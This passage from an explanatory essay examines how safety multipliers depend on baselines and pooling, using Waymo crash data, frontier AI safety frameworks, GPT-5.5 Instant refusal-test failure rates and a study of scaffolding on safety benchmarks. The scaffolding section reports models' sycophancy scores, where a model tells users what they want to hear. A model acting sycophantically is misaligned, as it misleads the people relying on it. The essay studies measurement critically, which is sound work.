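The multiplier of 3.8 is almost certainly too low, because some human crashes go unreported. When San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police files, it found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries. But the 5.6 depends on a national estimate based on data more than a decade old, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to use both versions as bounds. Waymo's headline uses only the corrected version, although its downloadable data have also included comparisons with the "observed" rate.

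Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag opens, so they are a useful check. Its cars had 0.29 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.61, a multiplier of about 5.5. That is very close to the corrected figure for injuries, which suggests that Waymo's overall advantage doesn't come from the correction.

The gap between the cities' multipliers is much smaller for airbag crashes. San Francisco's multiplier is about 6 and Los Angeles's is about 4.4, compared with 10 and 2.9 for injury crashes. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.5 times as many injury crashes as airbag crashes, while those in Los Angeles have only twice as many. San Francisco may have more collisions that injure someone without setting off an airbag, such as collisions with pedestrians, or people there may report minor injuries more often. Either way, a good part of San Francisco's tenfold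 multiplier comes from how often human crashes there are recorded as injury crashes.

### Average drivers and better drivers

Each of these choices corrects a real mismatch, and most of them raise the human rate. A less suitable baseline would give a much lower multiplier. Waymo's would be 2.6 against the national rate for injury crashes on ordinary streets, which is 1.76 per million miles after the correction. Waymo advises against using a national average because its cars drive in places where people crash more often.

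Other adjustments would lower the human rate, but Waymo makes none of them in its main comparison. Its benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it uses this benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, as researchers did for earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It also says it lacks the data for narrower groups. For example, a crash rate for sober drivers requires an estimate of how many miles people drive sober, and no public source provides one for each city.

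Both reasons are sound, but they don't make the average driver the right baseline for every decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace a cross-section of its traffic can use the average. A sober, careful person with a new car is probably safer than average and so has less to gain. The gain also depends on the time of day. Waymo (2026) compared 127 million of its miles with human driving matched by place, day and hour, and found 359 fewer injury crashes. More than half of that reduction, 189 crashes, came between 8 pm and 4 am.

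Waymo has tried some stricter baselines:

- **An attentive driver.** For Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), the company compared its system in simulation with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, and the system avoided collisions better. Real people aren't always in that state, so nobody can measure how many miles they drive in it, and this baseline has no crash rate.
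- **Newer cars.** In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That lowers the multiplier from 12.5 to 10.
- **Professional drivers.** Waymo says that no public source has both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across the range of outcomes it reports.

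Researchers have made partial comparisons with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, used the mileage and crashes that Uber reported to California's regulator. An earlier study, which Scanlon and colleagues discuss, recorded 5.6 million miles in San Francisco, mostly by ride-hailing drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues' own estimates for all drivers on the city's streets are 10.5 or 17.6, depending on how they correct for unreported crashes. Professionals probably do not crash four to six times as often as everyone else. The earlier study used insurance records and sensors in the cars, so it probably picked up many minor collisions that are never reported to the police. A baseline of professional drivers could make Waymo look better or worse, depending on what counts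 as a crash.

### Outside criticism

Critics have objected more to Waymo making all of the adjustments itself than to any single adjustment. Zipper's (2026) Bloomberg article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* quoted the researcher Henry Liu, who found the numbers promising but had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the cars put people in harm's way about 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. Quartz also reports complaints that the cars drive only on pre-mapped city roads and that there have been too few of the most severe crashes to support firm conclusions.

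Waymo answers that its papers have passed peer review and that anyone can repeat the analysis, since the crash reports go to a federal agency and the mileage is free to download. It credits two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the revisions it made to its method in October 2024. In that update, Waymo began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which added a few crashes to its total.

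In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The analysis is only partly independent of Waymo, because it relies on Waymo's mileage and its lead author, Eric Teoh, had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But to account for unreported crashes, the IIHS team reduced the driverless count instead of raising the human one. They went through the companies' crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

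The IIHS team found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. For all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property, the reduction was 68%, a multiplier of 3.1. The results for single cities look nothing like Waymo's:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
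| Phoenix | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Austin | 6.2 | 0.96 |

San Francisco has by far the best multiplier in Waymo's data but a much worse one than Los Angeles or Phoenix in the IIHS data. This comparison leaves out Austin, where the IIHS team had few miles. The likely cause of San Francisco's discrepancy is again the baseline. California doesn't require police forces to send the state their records of crashes without injuries, and some send few or none. In Scanlon and colleagues' data, 68% of the vehicles in San Francisco's police-reported crashes were in crashes with an injury, compared with 29% around Phoenix. If minor crashes are missing from San Francisco's records and the IIHS team used those records, the team's human crash rate for the city is too low, which makes Waymo's multiplier there too low as well.

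In later release notes, Waymo (2025) gave this gap in California's records as a reason for removing police-reported crashes from its main page, while keeping them in the downloads. The decision is defensible, but it also took a less flattering type of comparison off that page.

Nobody can calculate a multiplier for most other robotaxi companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that only a few operators make their mileage available, so it compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show which cars crash less.

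### Baselines for language models

Human drivers are an obvious baseline for a robotaxi, but language models have no equally obvious one. Developers use at least four baselines: the previous model, the same model without its safeguards, a competitor's model, and a person who has only a search engine.

In an invented example, a developer asks testers to attempt a harmful task using its new model with safeguards in place, and 12% succeed.

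| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Safety multiplier | What the developer could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without safeguards | 40% | 3.3 | "Our safeguards prevent 70% of misuse" |
| A competitor's model | 24% | 2.0 | "Half the risk of a leading competitor" |
| The developer's previous model | 11% | 0.92 | "Risk is up 9% on our last model" |
| A person with a search engine | 10% | 0.83 | "Risk is up 20% on a web search" |

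All four statements are true of the same 12%, but two make the release sound like a safety improvement and two make it sound like a new danger.

The comparison with an unprotected model is useful for judging the safeguards, but it gives the developer a higher multiplier for building a more dangerous model. If the next version helped 60% of testers without safeguards and still 12% with them, the multiplier would rise from 3.3 to 5, although the protected model would be no safer than before. Using a competitor's model as the baseline creates a similar problem. If the competitor's safeguards got worse and the success rate with its model rose from 24% to 36%, the developer could claim to be three times safer instead of twice, even though its own model hadn't changed.

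The previous model is a suitable baseline for a company that already uses it and is deciding whether to upgrade, provided the baseline includes the company's existing safeguards. For example, the customer who already runs AutoReview with Sol gets a multiplier of 2.4 instead of 9.2. The previous model is a less suitable baseline for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous ability to the public, because that model may itself have added to the risk.

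### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

AI developers' frameworks for handling severe risks rely on a related idea, *marginal risk*, which is the risk that a model adds relative to some baseline, as opposed to the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this a sensible approach in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so their absolute probability is very hard to estimate, but comparing two groups of testers is feasible.

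The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* assumes a person has no AI model and must rely on books, colleagues and web searches. A *post-AI baseline* also includes models already available. In its February 2025 safety framework, Amazon described the threshold as "material uplift" beyond other public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Microsoft's framework of the same month mentioned currently available open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, so its baseline was explicitly post-AI.

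A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a harmful task without AI, and that each new model raises the success rate by a tenth over the best previous model. The first model brings it to 11%, the second to 12.1%, and the eighth to 21.4%. Each developer can correctly report an increase of only 10%, without anyone reporting that the risk has more than doubled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to such "risk creep".

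A pre-AI baseline would reveal the doubling, but once seven models are available, the eighth developer can't bring back the world without AI by withholding its own. If it uses only the pre-AI baseline, it will blame its model for harm that people could do anyway. The post-AI figure is therefore better for judging what one release changes, while the pre-AI figure is better for judging how much protection society now needs. A developer can report both from one trial by adding a third group of testers. It can also choose a baseline with a fixed date, such as the models of 2023, which doesn't change as new models appear.

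### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

Some frameworks go further and let a developer weaken its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with less protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 frameworks published by companies and other organisations by October 2025 refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

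Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. The October 2024 version was broader, and the May 2025 revision kept its wording. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

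OpenAI's April 2025 framework set more conditions. Before reducing its safeguards, the company would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a model. The reduction could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI would have to announce it and remain more protective than the rival. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed lower security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

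The argument for these provisions is that strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm if anyone who wants to misuse it can get the same help elsewhere. The safeguards still take money and time, and a careful developer may fall behind a careless one. They also block some legitimate users, as OpenAI concedes about its own safeguards.

That reasoning works only if people who want to do harm know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, especially the last. Two models with different strengths may help more together than either does alone. A developer would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold, so judging a rival's model reliably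 seems difficult.

For accidents, the argument fails even if all three conditions hold. A model that gives dangerous medical advice harms the people who use that model. If a second developer weakens its safeguards to match, it puts its own users in more danger, and the first developer's bad record does not protect them. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

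The provisions also make the least careful developer's choices matter to everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival limits how far OpenAI would fall, but that limit drops whenever the rival becomes less safe. In the invented trial, a developer whose users succeed 12% of the time could let that rate nearly double, to 23%, and still have a multiplier above 1 against a competitor at 24%.

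### The ceiling on uplift ratios

The baseline also limits how large some ratios can get. To measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task, a developer can run an *uplift trial*, which compares a group that has the model with a control group that does not. The uplift ratio is the first group's success rate divided by the control group's. It is a relative risk, so a larger number here means more danger.

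If the control group succeeds with probability *b* and the group with the model succeeds with probability *p*, the uplift ratio is *p*/*b*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/*b*. If a quarter of the control group succeeds, a model that makes every user succeed has an uplift ratio of only 4.

That matters when a developer uses a ratio as a warning threshold. Suppose it decides in advance that an uplift of 5 would call for stronger safeguards:

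| Control group's success rate | Highest possible uplift | Success rate with the model that would reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
| 50% | 2 | Impossible |

In the last two rows, nothing the model does can trigger the alarm. The same limit applies if the developer grades the work on a scale with a maximum score. In that case, *b* is the control group's average score divided by the maximum. The limit doesn't apply to ratios of time, such as AISI's 40-fold increase in the hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards, because hours have no upper limit.

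The choice between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline changes the highest possible uplift. If people with a search engine succeed 10% of the time, the ceiling is 10. If the control group may also use last year's models and succeeds 40% of the time, the ceiling falls to 2.5. A threshold that made sense for the first design would be unreachable in the second, so a developer that updates its control group must also update its threshold. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This puts *b* at zero, where the ratio has no ceiling but is also undefined.

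Small trials make the ceiling on uplift uncertain. If two of eight people in the control group succeed, the highest possible uplift is 4. If one more succeeds by chance, the maximum drops to 2.7, and the measured uplift falls by a third even though the results of the group with the model are unchanged.

The difference in percentage points avoids some of this problem. A rise from 50% to 100% is an uplift of only 2, but it adds 50 successes per 100 attempts. Researchers can also use the *odds ratio*, which compares successes per failure and has no ceiling. Going from 25% to 75% is an uplift of 3 but an odds ratio of 9. However, few readers find odds intuitive, and the success rate with the model may matter more than either ratio for a decision about safeguards. A developer could set its threshold on that rate, for example at half of all testers succeeding. Testers using the model could then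 reach it however well the control group did.

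## How pooling different tasks into one ratio can mislead

Even against a suitable baseline, a single multiplier averages over every kind of task. The invented office agent has multipliers of 20 for drafting, 2 for account changes and 0.5 for irreversible actions. The vendor's 13.4 is an average of these, and drafting has the most weight in it because the old version made almost all of its mistakes there.

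### The pooled-ratio formula

Sort the tasks into classes and suppose that both systems do the same tasks. Let *f* be a class's share of all baseline failures and *r* the relative risk within that class. Drafting accounts for 94.74% of the old agent's failures, and the new version cuts them to a twentieth, so the remaining drafting failures equal 0.9474 × 0.05, or 4.7%, of the old total. Adding up the classes gives the pooled figure:

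pooled relative risk = sum over all classes of (*f* × *r*)

For the office agent, that is 0.9474 × 0.05 + 0.0521 × 0.5 + 0.00053 × 2 = 0.0745, and 1 / 0.0745 is 13.4.

Irreversible actions have a weight of only 0.00053, so most changes in their failure rate barely affect the result. If the new version failed at all 1,000 of its irreversible actions each month, total failures would rise from 1,415 to 2,395, and the vendor could still call the new version 7.9 times safer. Unless someone weights failures by the harm they cause, a deleted record counts the same as a badly worded letter.

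A common kind of failure that doesn't improve limits the pooled multiplier. If 10% of baseline failures are of this kind, the multiplier can't exceed 10, even if the system eliminates every other failure.

The weights also reflect one user's mix of tasks. If a firm gave the agent only the account changes and irreversible actions from the same list, its failures would fall from 1,000 to 515, a multiplier of 1.9.

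### Simpson's paradox

The formula assumes that both systems face the same mix of tasks. If the mix differs, the pooled ratio can point in the wrong direction, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, a new system fails more often than the old one at both easy and hard tasks:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10 failures in 1,000 (1%) | 27 failures in 1,800 (1.5%) |
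| Hard tasks | 200 failures in 1,000 (20%) | 50 failures in 200 (25%) |
| All tasks | 210 failures in 2,000 (10.5%) | 77 failures in 2,000 (3.85%) |

The pooled rate falls from 10.5% for the old system to 3.85% for the new one, which makes the new system look 2.7 times safer. But 90% of the new system's tasks were easy, compared with half of the old system's.

We can separate the two effects by calculating how often the old system would have failed on the new system's tasks, which is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Changing the mix accounts for a multiplier of 10.5 / 2.9 = 3.6, and changing the system accounts for 2.9 / 3.85 = 0.75. Their product is the misleading 2.7. On the old system's half-and-half mix, the new system would fail at 13.25% of tasks, a multiplier of 0.79.

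This can happen without anyone cheating. Staff who have learned where an old agent fails may keep the hard cases for themselves, so the new agent gets easier tasks than the old one did. The remedy is to apply both systems' rates on each type of task to one fixed mix of tasks, ideally the mix the user expects. Waymo does this for location when it weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive.

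### Waymo's crashes by type

A pooled figure can be fair and still conceal large differences. Waymo divides its injury crashes by type and compares each count with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 27 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 1.9 |
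| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 13 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 36 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 5.7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 7.2 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 2.4 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 5.4 |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 6.7 |

These rows add up to 989 crashes expected of human drivers and 167 actual Waymo crashes. Both totals are slightly lower than in Waymo's overall comparison, so the pooled multiplier is 5.9 instead of 5.6. Intersection crashes make up 41% of the human total, and Waymo almost eliminates them. Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the human total but 53% of Waymo's. Even if Waymo eliminated every other type of crash, its multiplier on these figures would rise only to 11.

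Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the table includes robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind. A careful driver can do less to avoid such crashes, which may partly explain why the front-to-rear figure is so much weaker. If the correction for unreported injuries affects all crash types equally, the front-to-rear multiplier would be about 1.3 without it. The uncorrected counts of airbag crashes show the same pattern, with 95% fewer at intersections and 41% fewer front-to-rear.

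The breakdown by crash type matters most when the cars go somewhere new. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, which have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. Removing intersection, pedestrian and cyclist crashes from the table leaves 427 expected crashes and 136 actual ones, a multiplier of 3.1. This shows how far the multiplier can fall when only the mix of crashes changes and Waymo's performance on each remaining type stays the same. It isn't a forecast for freeways, where speeds are higher and each type may have a different ratio.

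### GPT-5.5 Instant's scores by category

Language models can improve in one category and get worse in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of acceptable replies in eight categories of difficult test prompts, for the new model and for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. Subtracting the scores from 100% gives failure rates:

| Category | Failures, GPT-5.3 Instant | Failures, GPT-5.5 Instant | Multiplier |
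|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 7.3% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.5% | 6.6% | 1.1 |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.95 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | 0.82 |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | 0.74 |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | 0.55 |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | 0.45 |
| Extremism | 0% | 5.7% | Undefined |

With equal weight for each category, the average failure rate rises from 9.9% to 14.3%, a multiplier of 0.69. An operator whose users mostly ask about fraud would get a different multiplier from one that runs a horror fiction site.

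Extremism has no multiplier because GPT-5.3 Instant had no recorded failures there. In the pooled formula, *f* is then zero and *r* is undefined, but the new failures still belong in the total. A vendor that left out the category because it has no ratio would omit a rise in the failure rate from 0% to 5.7%. The choice of predecessor also matters here. GPT-5.2 Instant failed on 1.9% of these prompts, so using it as the predecessor would give a multiplier of 0.33.

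Only the changes for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts the prompts that exactly one of the two models failed and calculates how easily chance could produce the imbalance between the models. The company calls the models "comparable" in the other six categories. That is generous for hate, where the failure rate rose by 7.7 percentage points, more than the significant rise of 5.1 points for sexual content. The larger rise probably wasn't significant because the hate category has fewer prompts, but the table doesn't give their number. A small test can miss a real deterioration, so a result that isn't significant is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

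OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that it applies in ChatGPT, so the rates don't describe the finished product. It also used deliberately hard prompts, as it did in its GPT-5 tests.

### Opposite effects under one average

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of cancelling effects. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researcher fixed the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Gringras tested six models, as they stood in February 2026, on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, which is software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting up a task or adding a round of criticism. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 60,112 answers.

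One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and then combines the results. It lowered the pooled share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%. The failure rate therefore rose from 24.1% to 31.4%, which gives a multiplier of 0.77 (24.1 divided by 31.4). The effect varied widely across benchmarks. The share of correct answers fell by 19.3 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, while results improved on a test of whether models refuse the right requests.

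On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce improved the pooled score by a negligible 0.4 points. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 got better by 18.8 points. A company that read only the average would conclude that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy, which is wrong for both models.

The same data contain a real case of an unequal mix. Gemini 3 Pro's pooled score for direct answers is 89.6% and Opus's is 85.2%, but Gemini's average leaves out sycophancy, the hardest of the four benchmarks, because a different version of Gemini had answered those questions by mistake. Opus scored 49% on sycophancy, according to Gringras's blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Without that benchmark, Opus would average about 94%, and its failure rate of roughly 6% would be lower than Gemini's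 10.4%.

Gringras traced much of the map-reduce effect to question format. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. In a smaller follow-up, five models answered the same bias questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They failed 5.7% of the multiple-choice versions and 0.8% of the open-ended ones, a multiplier of about 7 with no change to any model. Software scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the gap reflects both how the questions were asked and how the answers were scored.

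Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite safety score from these benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether such a score is useless or very good. He concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on one composite number. He discloses a conflict of interest, having built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models he tested. When he left Opus out, map-reduce still lowered the pooled score, by 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

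### How meta-analysis handles differing effects

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials of one treatment from different hospitals and countries, which they call *meta-analysis*. They use two main models:

- A *fixed-effect* model assumes that the treatment has the same true effect everywhere, so the results of trials differ only by chance.
- A *random-effects* model assumes that the true effect itself varies from trial to trial, and it estimates the average of those effects.

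*Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) illustrates why this distinction matters with two invented sets of ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both sets give the same average effect, −0.33 on a standardised scale, and the same 95% confidence interval, −0.48 to −0.18. In the first set, the results differ only by chance, so −0.33 is the best estimate of the drug's effect in any setting. In the second, the true effects vary so much that the drug may not work in some settings.

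Researchers usually report this variation, or *heterogeneity*, with a statistic called *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. It is 0% in the first set and 71% in the second. Because *I*² is a proportion, it doesn't measure how large the differences are. As *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* explains, an *I*² of 90% could mean that all the effects are large and beneficial or that they range from benefit to harm. With very large trials, trivial differences can produce a high *I*².

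A *prediction interval* is more useful to somebody with a decision to make. It estimates the range in which the true effect would lie in a new setting similar to those already studied:

average effect ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²)

Here *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects between settings, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a factor that is larger when there are few studies. A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as trials accumulate, but the prediction interval can't become much narrower than the real spread between settings. For the second set of blood pressure trials, the prediction interval runs from −0.76 to 0.09, and the values above zero mean the drug would do nothing or slight harm.

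Doctors have often overlooked this. Riley and colleagues found that none of 44 Cochrane reviews that used random effects correctly described the result as an average. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) calculated prediction intervals for 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3%, it included an opposite effect as large as the average.

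In one of IntHout and colleagues' examples, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps gave an average effect of −0.51, with a standard error of 0.227 and a *τ*² of 0.148. With *t* = 2.45, the prediction interval is −0.51 ± 1.09, or −1.60 to 0.58. IntHout and colleagues put the probability that steroids would do no good in a new trial at 14.7%. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that researchers routinely report such a figure, the share of comparable studies in which they would expect a relevant benefit or harm.

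Waymo's five cities allow a rough version of the same calculation. Their multipliers for injury crashes range from 2.9 to 10. If we treat the human rates as exact and work with logarithms, as is usual for ratios, the average multiplier is about 5.3, with a confidence interval of roughly 3.3 to 8.4. The prediction interval for a sixth city is roughly 1 to 29. Another standard way of estimating *τ* widens this interval to between 0.6 and 46.

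The calculation shows that five multipliers are too few to predict a sixth with any precision, even when each is well supported. It does not justify concluding that robotaxis may well be no safer than human drivers in the next city, because much of the prediction interval's width comes from having only five cities from which to estimate the spread.

### What carries over to AI tasks

The most useful lesson from meta-analysis is to treat a pooled multiplier as an average over its tasks and to report the spread as well. For example, a developer with results in 20 categories could report the lowest multiplier and the share of categories below 1 without advanced statistics.

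The prediction interval is harder to transfer. It is valid only if new settings are similar enough to those already studied that any of them could have been in the original set, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. It also normally assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. Even for medical trials, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution when the intervals are right on average.

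AI tasks seldom meet these conditions. OpenAI took its eight categories from its content policies rather than drawing them at random from a larger population of possible categories, and Waymo chooses its cities. We could learn little about a new task, such as running a payroll, from an interval based on drafting, account changes and irreversible actions, because nobody knows whether payroll resembles any of the three.

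An organisation doesn't need a prediction interval for tasks it already has. The office agent does only three classes of task, so the company can put its own failure shares and the relative risk for each class into the pooled formula. The company needs a random-effects model only to predict the relative risk for a class that nobody has tested, and a trial on that class would be more informative.

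### Ratios, differences and odds

The main argument for multipliers is that they may carry over to new settings better than other measures. If a safeguard prevents 80% of failures in every setting, each user can multiply their own failure rate by 0.2 to get the rate to expect with the safeguard. Doctors routinely estimate a patient's risk without treatment and multiply it by the relative risk from a trial, as the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines on medical evidence recommend. The absolute reduction from the same trial would be wrong for any patient whose starting risk differed from that of the trial's participants.

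Engels and colleagues (2000) and Deeks (2002) surveyed published meta-analyses and found some support for this view: ratios varied less between trials than differences did. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) includes a stronger statement, that "a more or less constant RR is usually the case", where RR is the relative risk. But Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that other researchers have challenged the evidence, partly because the usual tests detect variation in differences more readily than variation in odds ratios, so differences may look less stable than they are.

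Waymo's cities illustrate both the strength of ratios and their limits. Suppose someone knew only the overall results and the human crash rate in each city, and predicted Waymo's rate by assuming either a constant difference of 3.10 or a constant relative risk of 0.18:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Predicted for Waymo, constant difference | Predicted for Waymo, constant ratio | Actual Waymo rate |
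|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | −1.15 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | −0.61 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 3.34 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 3.61 | 1.19 | 0.67 |

The difference gives impossible negative rates in two cities and rates that are far too high in two others. The ratio does much better, but simply assuming that Waymo will have its overall rate of 0.67 everywhere is more accurate than the ratio in every city except Austin. This may be partly because cities record human crashes differently. But a robotaxi also replaces the human driver altogether, so there is no strong reason for its crash rate to be a fixed fraction of the human rate.

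Some statisticians would replace the relative risk with the odds ratio, which compares failures per success. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue that the relative risk depends on both the strength of an effect and how common the outcome is. As an outcome becomes more common, the relative risk moves towards 1, even if the odds ratio stays the same. They found this pattern in 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews, and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

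If an odds ratio of 0.2 held on every task, the safety multiplier would be 5 − 4*b*, where *b* is the baseline failure rate. It would be 4.96 at a baseline of 1%, 3 at 50% and 1.4 at 90%. The choice between the two measures hardly matters for rare failures, but it matters a lot when a developer takes a multiplier from a very hard test, on which the old model failed half the time, and applies it to everyday use.

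Xiao, Chu and colleagues replied in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021) that the reasoning of Doi and colleagues is circular, because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant. They examined 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and reported that odds ratios are correlated with baseline risk too. In an earlier response, *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, they had recommended a model that estimates the baseline risk and the effect together, so that researchers can report a separate effect for each level of risk.

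Doi and colleagues reaffirmed their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), and the dispute continues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats their point that a relative risk can't stay constant across widely varying baselines because it has an upper limit. Uplift ratios have the same limit. But the objection applies only to increases in risk. If a treatment or safeguard divides the failure rate by 5, the result is never an impossible rate, whatever the baseline.

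A pooled odds ratio can also fall outside the range of the odds ratios for the separate groups of tasks. Suppose half of a system's tasks have a baseline failure rate of 10% and half have 90%, and a new version has an odds ratio of 0.2 in each half. The rates fall to 2.2% and 64.3%. Over all tasks, failures drop from 50% to 33.2%, an odds ratio of 0.5, even though both versions did the same tasks. A pooled relative risk always lies between the highest and lowest values for the separate groups if both versions have the same mix of tasks, which is a considerable advantage when one figure must summarise many kinds of task.

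### Choosing the measure by mechanism

The best theoretical case for multipliers goes back to Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and statistician, who asked in 1958 whether researchers should "count the living or the dead". She answered that it depends on the direction of the effect. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains the reasoning with Sheps's own examples. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise get polio, so its natural measure is the share of those cases it prevents. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise survive, so its natural measure is the share of those people it kills.

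Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, turn this into a causal model. Each person either has or lacks some hidden feature, which they call a switch, that decides whether the treatment works. For penicillin, the switch might be an infection with a strain of bacteria that the drug kills. If a share *q* of people have the switch, the drug prevents a share *q* of the bad outcomes, and a baseline risk of *b* becomes

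new risk = *b* × (1 − *q*)

The relative risk is 1 − *q*. It doesn't depend on *b*, so it is the same in a high-risk and a low-risk group as long as the switch is equally common in both.

A harmful effect works on the other side. Suppose a share *h* of people have a gene that makes them allergic to the drug. It can cause a reaction only in those who would not have had one anyway:

new risk = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*

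The relative risk now changes with the baseline, but the *survival ratio*, which divides the new success rate by the old one, is always 1 − *h*. Sheps's rule therefore uses the ratio of failures for interventions that reduce failures and the ratio of successes for interventions that add failures. When failures are rare, applying a constant ratio of successes is nearly the same as adding a fixed number of percentage points to the failure rate. Some doctors already follow this approach by combining relative benefits with absolute harms.

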